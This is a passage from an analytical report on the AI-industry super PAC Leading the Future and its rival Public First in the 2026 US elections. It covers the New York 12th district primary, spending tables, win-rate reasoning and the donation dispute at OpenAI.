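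The polls help somewhat in choosing between these explanations, though the early ones came from interested parties. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reported a survey for the campaign of George Conway, a rival candidate and prominent Trump critic. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* reported another from Dream NYC, a pro-Bores super PAC. Independent polls followed from Emerson College Polling, in *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling*, and from the Siena Research Institute, which surveyed voters aged 50 and over for the seniors' organisation AARP (2026).

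| Poll | Date | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefly (for Dream NYC) | Late February | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| GQR (for Conway) | 25 February to 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Emerson College Polling | May | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Siena for AARP (aged 50 and over) | 27 May to 1 June | 21% | 32% | Not given |
| Result | 23 June | 35% | 39% | Distant third |

Bores's support rose while LTF's ads ran, or at worst held steady until May and then rose, which suggests the ads did not badly damage him. They may still have slowed him. The gap was about four points, so Bores would have drawn level if two voters in every hundred had switched to him from Lasher. An $8.2 million campaign could plausibly have had an effect that small, and no poll in the table could detect it. But anyone who attributes the result to LTF's money also has to explain why a larger sum on Bores's side did not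 prevent his defeat.

Supporters of AI regulation argue that the attack helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before LTF got involved and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argues that such a backlash was to be expected because Fairshake had succeeded on an issue most voters pay little attention to, cryptocurrency, whereas Americans are starting to care intensely about AI. NPR also found that the many ads and mailers seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile.

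The attacks did bring Bores publicity, but his single-digit starting point is weaker evidence of their effect than Calvin suggests. LTF named Bores within weeks of his entering the race, when any state legislator would have been little known across the district. Bores and Lasher were tied at 11 per cent in GQR's poll, and by June Bores had gained 24 points and Lasher 28. Lasher gained his without the publicity of a super PAC attacking him. Some of Bores's rise must therefore have come from voters making up their minds, since about a third were undecided in early March.

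AI may also have decided few votes. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. LTF's shift in focus from the patchwork of state AI laws to ICE fits that finding, but LTF may instead have believed that voters cared about AI and disagreed with LTF.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Hochul also endorsed him, although Bores had written the AI law she signed. Lasher's base was on the Upper West Side, while Bores's was on the Upper East Side. Together with Bloomberg's $10 million, these factors are enough to explain a narrow Lasher win without LTF's help. Lasher had also been expected to win, according to Rogelberg.

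Bores's performance is harder to explain without LTF. He lost by about four points to Lasher, who had the backing of the retiring congressman, the governor and a billionaire former mayor. Bores received the national attention and much of the $19 million because LTF had singled him out. The most likely explanation is that the attack helped turn a little-known legislator into a serious contender, but not enough to overcome Lasher's other advantages. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe the same primary without LTF.

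LTF claimed no credit. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin, an advocate for the other side, took this as a sign that LTF knew it was not responsible. A simpler explanation is that Lasher's victory gave LTF little to celebrate, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said before the vote that his group would "win either way".

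On election night Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. LTF's policy gain in Congress was slight, because it had opposed one supporter of the RAISE Act and another had won. Any larger gain would have to come from the race's influence on politicians elsewhere. LTF had spent millions against the law's lead author and left its co-sponsor alone, so a cautious legislator might decide to vote for AI rules but let somebody else write them.

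## The other races, and the opposition it drew

Bores was the only candidate LTF spent significant money opposing. Citation Needed puts the network's spending against candidates at $8.2 million, the same as its spending against Bores alone. The other $29.4 million supported candidates in 49 races, with $18.8 million going to Republicans and $10.6 million to Democrats. That averages $600,000 a race, or about $500,000 without one expensive Senate race in South Carolina. LTF concentrated on Congress, though Arizona Capitol Times (2026) noted 18 endorsements in other races.

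### Modest sums for likely winners

Many of these candidates would probably have won anyway. Ritchie Torres, a sitting Democratic congressman from New York, received $1.1 million in support in a district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. White's *Election results* lists $2.8 million in support for Torres from AI and cryptocurrency groups combined, all but $5,000 of it during the primary.

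LTF followed the same approach with Republicans. It pledged $1.5 million to Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, according to Fox News, which described all three districts as reliably Republican. President Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan. LTF also promised $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma and $750,000 for House primaries in California and Washington state, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD.

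The table gives some examples. The figure for Chris Gober covers a single ad, so LTF's total for him may be higher.

| Candidate | Race | LTF's support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost in November |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois, 2nd district | $1.4 million | Lost the primary |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois, 8th district | $1.1 million | Won the primary |
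| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York, 15th district | $1.1 million | Won in November |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas, House seat | $372,000 | Won the primary |

About three quarters of LTF's election spending went to primaries. In a district that always elects the same party, the winner of that party's primary goes to Congress. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they can't use party labels to choose between the candidates, so a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can matter more than it would in November. A primary victory in a safe district is therefore better evidence of influence than the general election win that follows.

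Even so, LTF was rarely the only group helping a winning candidate. Bean, a former congresswoman and investment banker, also had support from cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups against a left-wing opponent, according to Common Dreams. Jackson, the son of the civil rights leader, was trying to return to Congress after nearly 14 years and wanted his district to share in the AI boom. He lost despite receiving more from LTF than any other Democrat. After the Illinois primaries in March, the Associated Press concluded in Fortune (2026) that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had "spent big and lost often".

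### Advertising about other subjects

Voters who saw the ads would rarely have known that AI was the reason for them. The ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight", and came closest to AI when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). NBC News found that LTF and its rival Public First were both running ads on immigration enforcement, Trump and health care instead of the policy they disagreed about.

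Groups with other causes also run ads on issues unrelated to their own. This is rational, because ads are meant to win votes and few people choose a member of Congress for his or her views on federal preemption. But if a candidate wins after an advertising campaign about Trump, LTF cannot treat the result as evidence that voters want light regulation of AI, though the winner may still be grateful to those who paid for the ads.

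### The general election

LTF spent heavily in the primaries but held back in the autumn. By 26 October it had put $7.4 million into general election races, and its latest reports then showed $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

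Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Public hostility is a plausible reason for the retreat, but a network that wants friends in both parties would have had reason to avoid close general elections anyway. Helping a Republican win a marginal seat also means helping to defeat a Democrat, and could help decide which party controls Congress, so it is much more likely to make enemies than spending in safe seats.

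*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that LTF spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The largest sum went to Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. She looked like another safe choice when she won her party's runoff in August with Trump's endorsement. Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) called her the heavy favourite and said no Democrat had won a Senate election in the state since 1998.

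She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan put LTF's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nearly $4.1 million the day after the vote, including money for the runoff. Citation Needed's tracker now shows $5.2 million. The differences probably reflect later filings. Nearly half the total came from Building the Future, the committee for candidates friendly to data centres, which began advertising only in mid-October.

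Anger about data centres could have made Graham's position worse without being the main reason she lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of her defeat, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that this anger helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. But Democrats also won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and Iowa, where data centres were not necessarily the main issue.

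Some summaries of the election make LTF's record look worse than it was. White found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but that LTF had spent money in only two of the twelve, South Carolina and North Carolina's 1st district. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, which was most of the money spent on the losing side. Another conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republicans in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas.

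LTF's candidates lost both of its races on White's list, though in North Carolina it had supported Laurie Buckhout only in the primary. In Montana, where American Mission spent about $590,000 on Flint, the race was still too close to call the next morning. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, also relayed by Stan, most Republicans lost whether LTF or its opponents had backed them. This suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than which AI group backed a candidate.

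LTF finished the election with just over $20 million, according to WIRED. The super PACs had raised about $76 million and spent $37.6 million on ads and $3.5 million on the known transfers to Florida and Build American AI, which would have left about $35 million. The difference of about $15 million presumably went to consultants, research, other transfers and running costs, unless one of the published totals is wrong.

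### What a win rate measures

LTF told Fox News during the primaries that it was expanding after a string of wins. A news article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office reported that 25 of 28 candidates backed by LTF (89 per cent) had won their primaries. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, had told NPR that whichever AI group won would use its victories to send a message to other candidates.

A super PAC can easily have a high win rate without influencing any race. Suppose it backs 20 candidates, of whom 18 are strong favourites, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning, and two are in even contests.

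- If the money has no effect at all, the group can expect about 18.1 wins, a rate of just over 90 per cent.
- If the money is very effective and raises the chances in the two even contests from 50 to 75 per cent, it can expect 18.6 wins, a rate of 93 per cent.

The difference is half a seat, which luck could easily hide. To estimate influence, one would have to know each candidate's chances before the spending began and then look mainly at the close races.

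Fairshake's results show the same problem. Its spokesman claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92 per cent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had backed losing candidates.

LTF deserves a little more credit for its primary record, since a district that is safe for a party may not be safe for a particular candidate. But some of its winners were incumbents or already had Trump's endorsement, and LTF tended to choose people who were likely to win. It tried hardest to change the result when it opposed Bores, who lost for several reasons, and when it supported Graham and Jackson, who both lost. In June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting "very little in return" after 35 elections, though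 a technology lobbyist told the magazine it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

### Public First

LTF's main opponent, Public First Action, has a very similar structure. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded it in 2025, after LTF's launch. It is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with three allied super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

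Public First's network wants AI companies to disclose more about their most advanced models, favours limits on exports of AI chips, and opposes federal preemption unless Congress provides adequate safeguards. Both it and LTF accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to the article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. Both also backed Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. American Mission paid $252,901 for media and text messages supporting Hern, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*, and Public First spent about $808,000 on him.

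Public First also gets much of its money from an AI company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the network, according to Sledge. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while well-funded groups opposed regulation, according to WYSU (2026).

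That may be a sincere reason, but Anthropic has a commercial interest too. It would have to obey the rules it supports, but a large company can usually afford compliance more easily than a new competitor. Voters therefore have grounds to examine its motives as closely as those of LTF's investors.

Public First Action is not allowed to use Anthropic's $40 million for elections, and a spokesman said the first gift was for educating the public about AI policy. But outsiders can't check how the nonprofit separates that money from the rest, because it does not have to disclose its donors. By late June it said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against LTF's attacks. Carson has said its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google.

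Much of the Public First network's election money passes through its nonprofit, Public First Action. In June, Citation Needed showed that the network's three super PACs had raised $12.9 million but spent about $23 million. Much of the difference came from Public First Action, which gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios. The criticism of LTF for the secrecy of Build American AI therefore applies to Public First too. Its super PACs are less transparent about their funding than LTF's, which got nearly all their reported money from named investors.

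Public First also had mixed results. It spent heavily on Bores, who lost, and spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in a primary; he lost in November. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $263,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska in his primary; he won re-election. After the election it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That was fair about Graham, but it left out the defeats of Public First's own candidates.

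### Asking candidates to refuse the money

Other opponents tried to make LTF's support embarrassing for candidates. In April 2026, advocacy groups wrote to Democrats asking them to refuse it. A promise to refuse it is harder to keep than a promise to refuse ordinary donations, because a super PAC can run ads for a candidate without the candidate's permission.

A candidate who agrees can publicly ask LTF to stay out of the race, disown its ads and return any direct donations from its backers. None of this prevents LTF from spending, but the campaign could still work by making candidates reluctant to appear friendly to LTF or by making its support a liability. It would matter most in Democratic primaries, where voters are more likely to object to a group funded by investors who also support Trump.

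Guardrails Alliance, the progressive super PAC that supported Bores, opposed LTF more directly. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. In North Carolina, it spent $612,000 against Buckhout, slightly more than LTF had spent to help her win the nomination. The Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept his seat. Some people at OpenAI also supported Guardrails Alliance.

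### The dispute at OpenAI

Greg Brockman has said he gave to LTF in a personal capacity. In a post on X at the end of 2025, he described his and his wife's political giving as support for American innovation and for better dialogue between government and the technology industry. But he was president of OpenAI, and some of its employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

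LTF had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but the money had not arrived by then. In a May interview, Brockman said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

OpenAI then tried to distance itself from the network. On 1 June its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The published post said, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

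Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack. He said he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become such a distraction. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not say that LTF's aims were wrong, and his wording allowed for a later gift.

The dispute continued after the message. According to Stan, some OpenAI employees announced in July that they would together give over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which opposes LTF. This was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given LTF.

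The public learned of Brockman's decision only on 30 September, when the New York Times reported it. For more than three months, candidates and rival donors could still have believed that another $25 million was coming. That may have helped LTF, since a threat to spend money can influence a politician whether or not the money exists. LTF and a representative for the Brockmans declined to comment to the Times.

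Guardrails Alliance credited the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. The group had an interest in saying so, but Brockman's message supports at least the claim about internal pressure. The message doesn't show whether he would have paid if LTF had been more successful or had spent its money differently. He wrote it before the Bores primary, so the result of that race cannot have been the reason for the reversal.

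In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was judging the results, not objecting to companies or their executives trying to influence elections. He spoke before the November vote, in which LTF's most heavily backed general election candidate lost.

LTF can carry its remaining $20 million into the next election cycle. The Brockmans supplied about a third of its super PACs' reported income, and Andreessen Horowitz supplied nearly all the rest. If the couple stopped giving, the network would depend on that one firm unless it found new donors.
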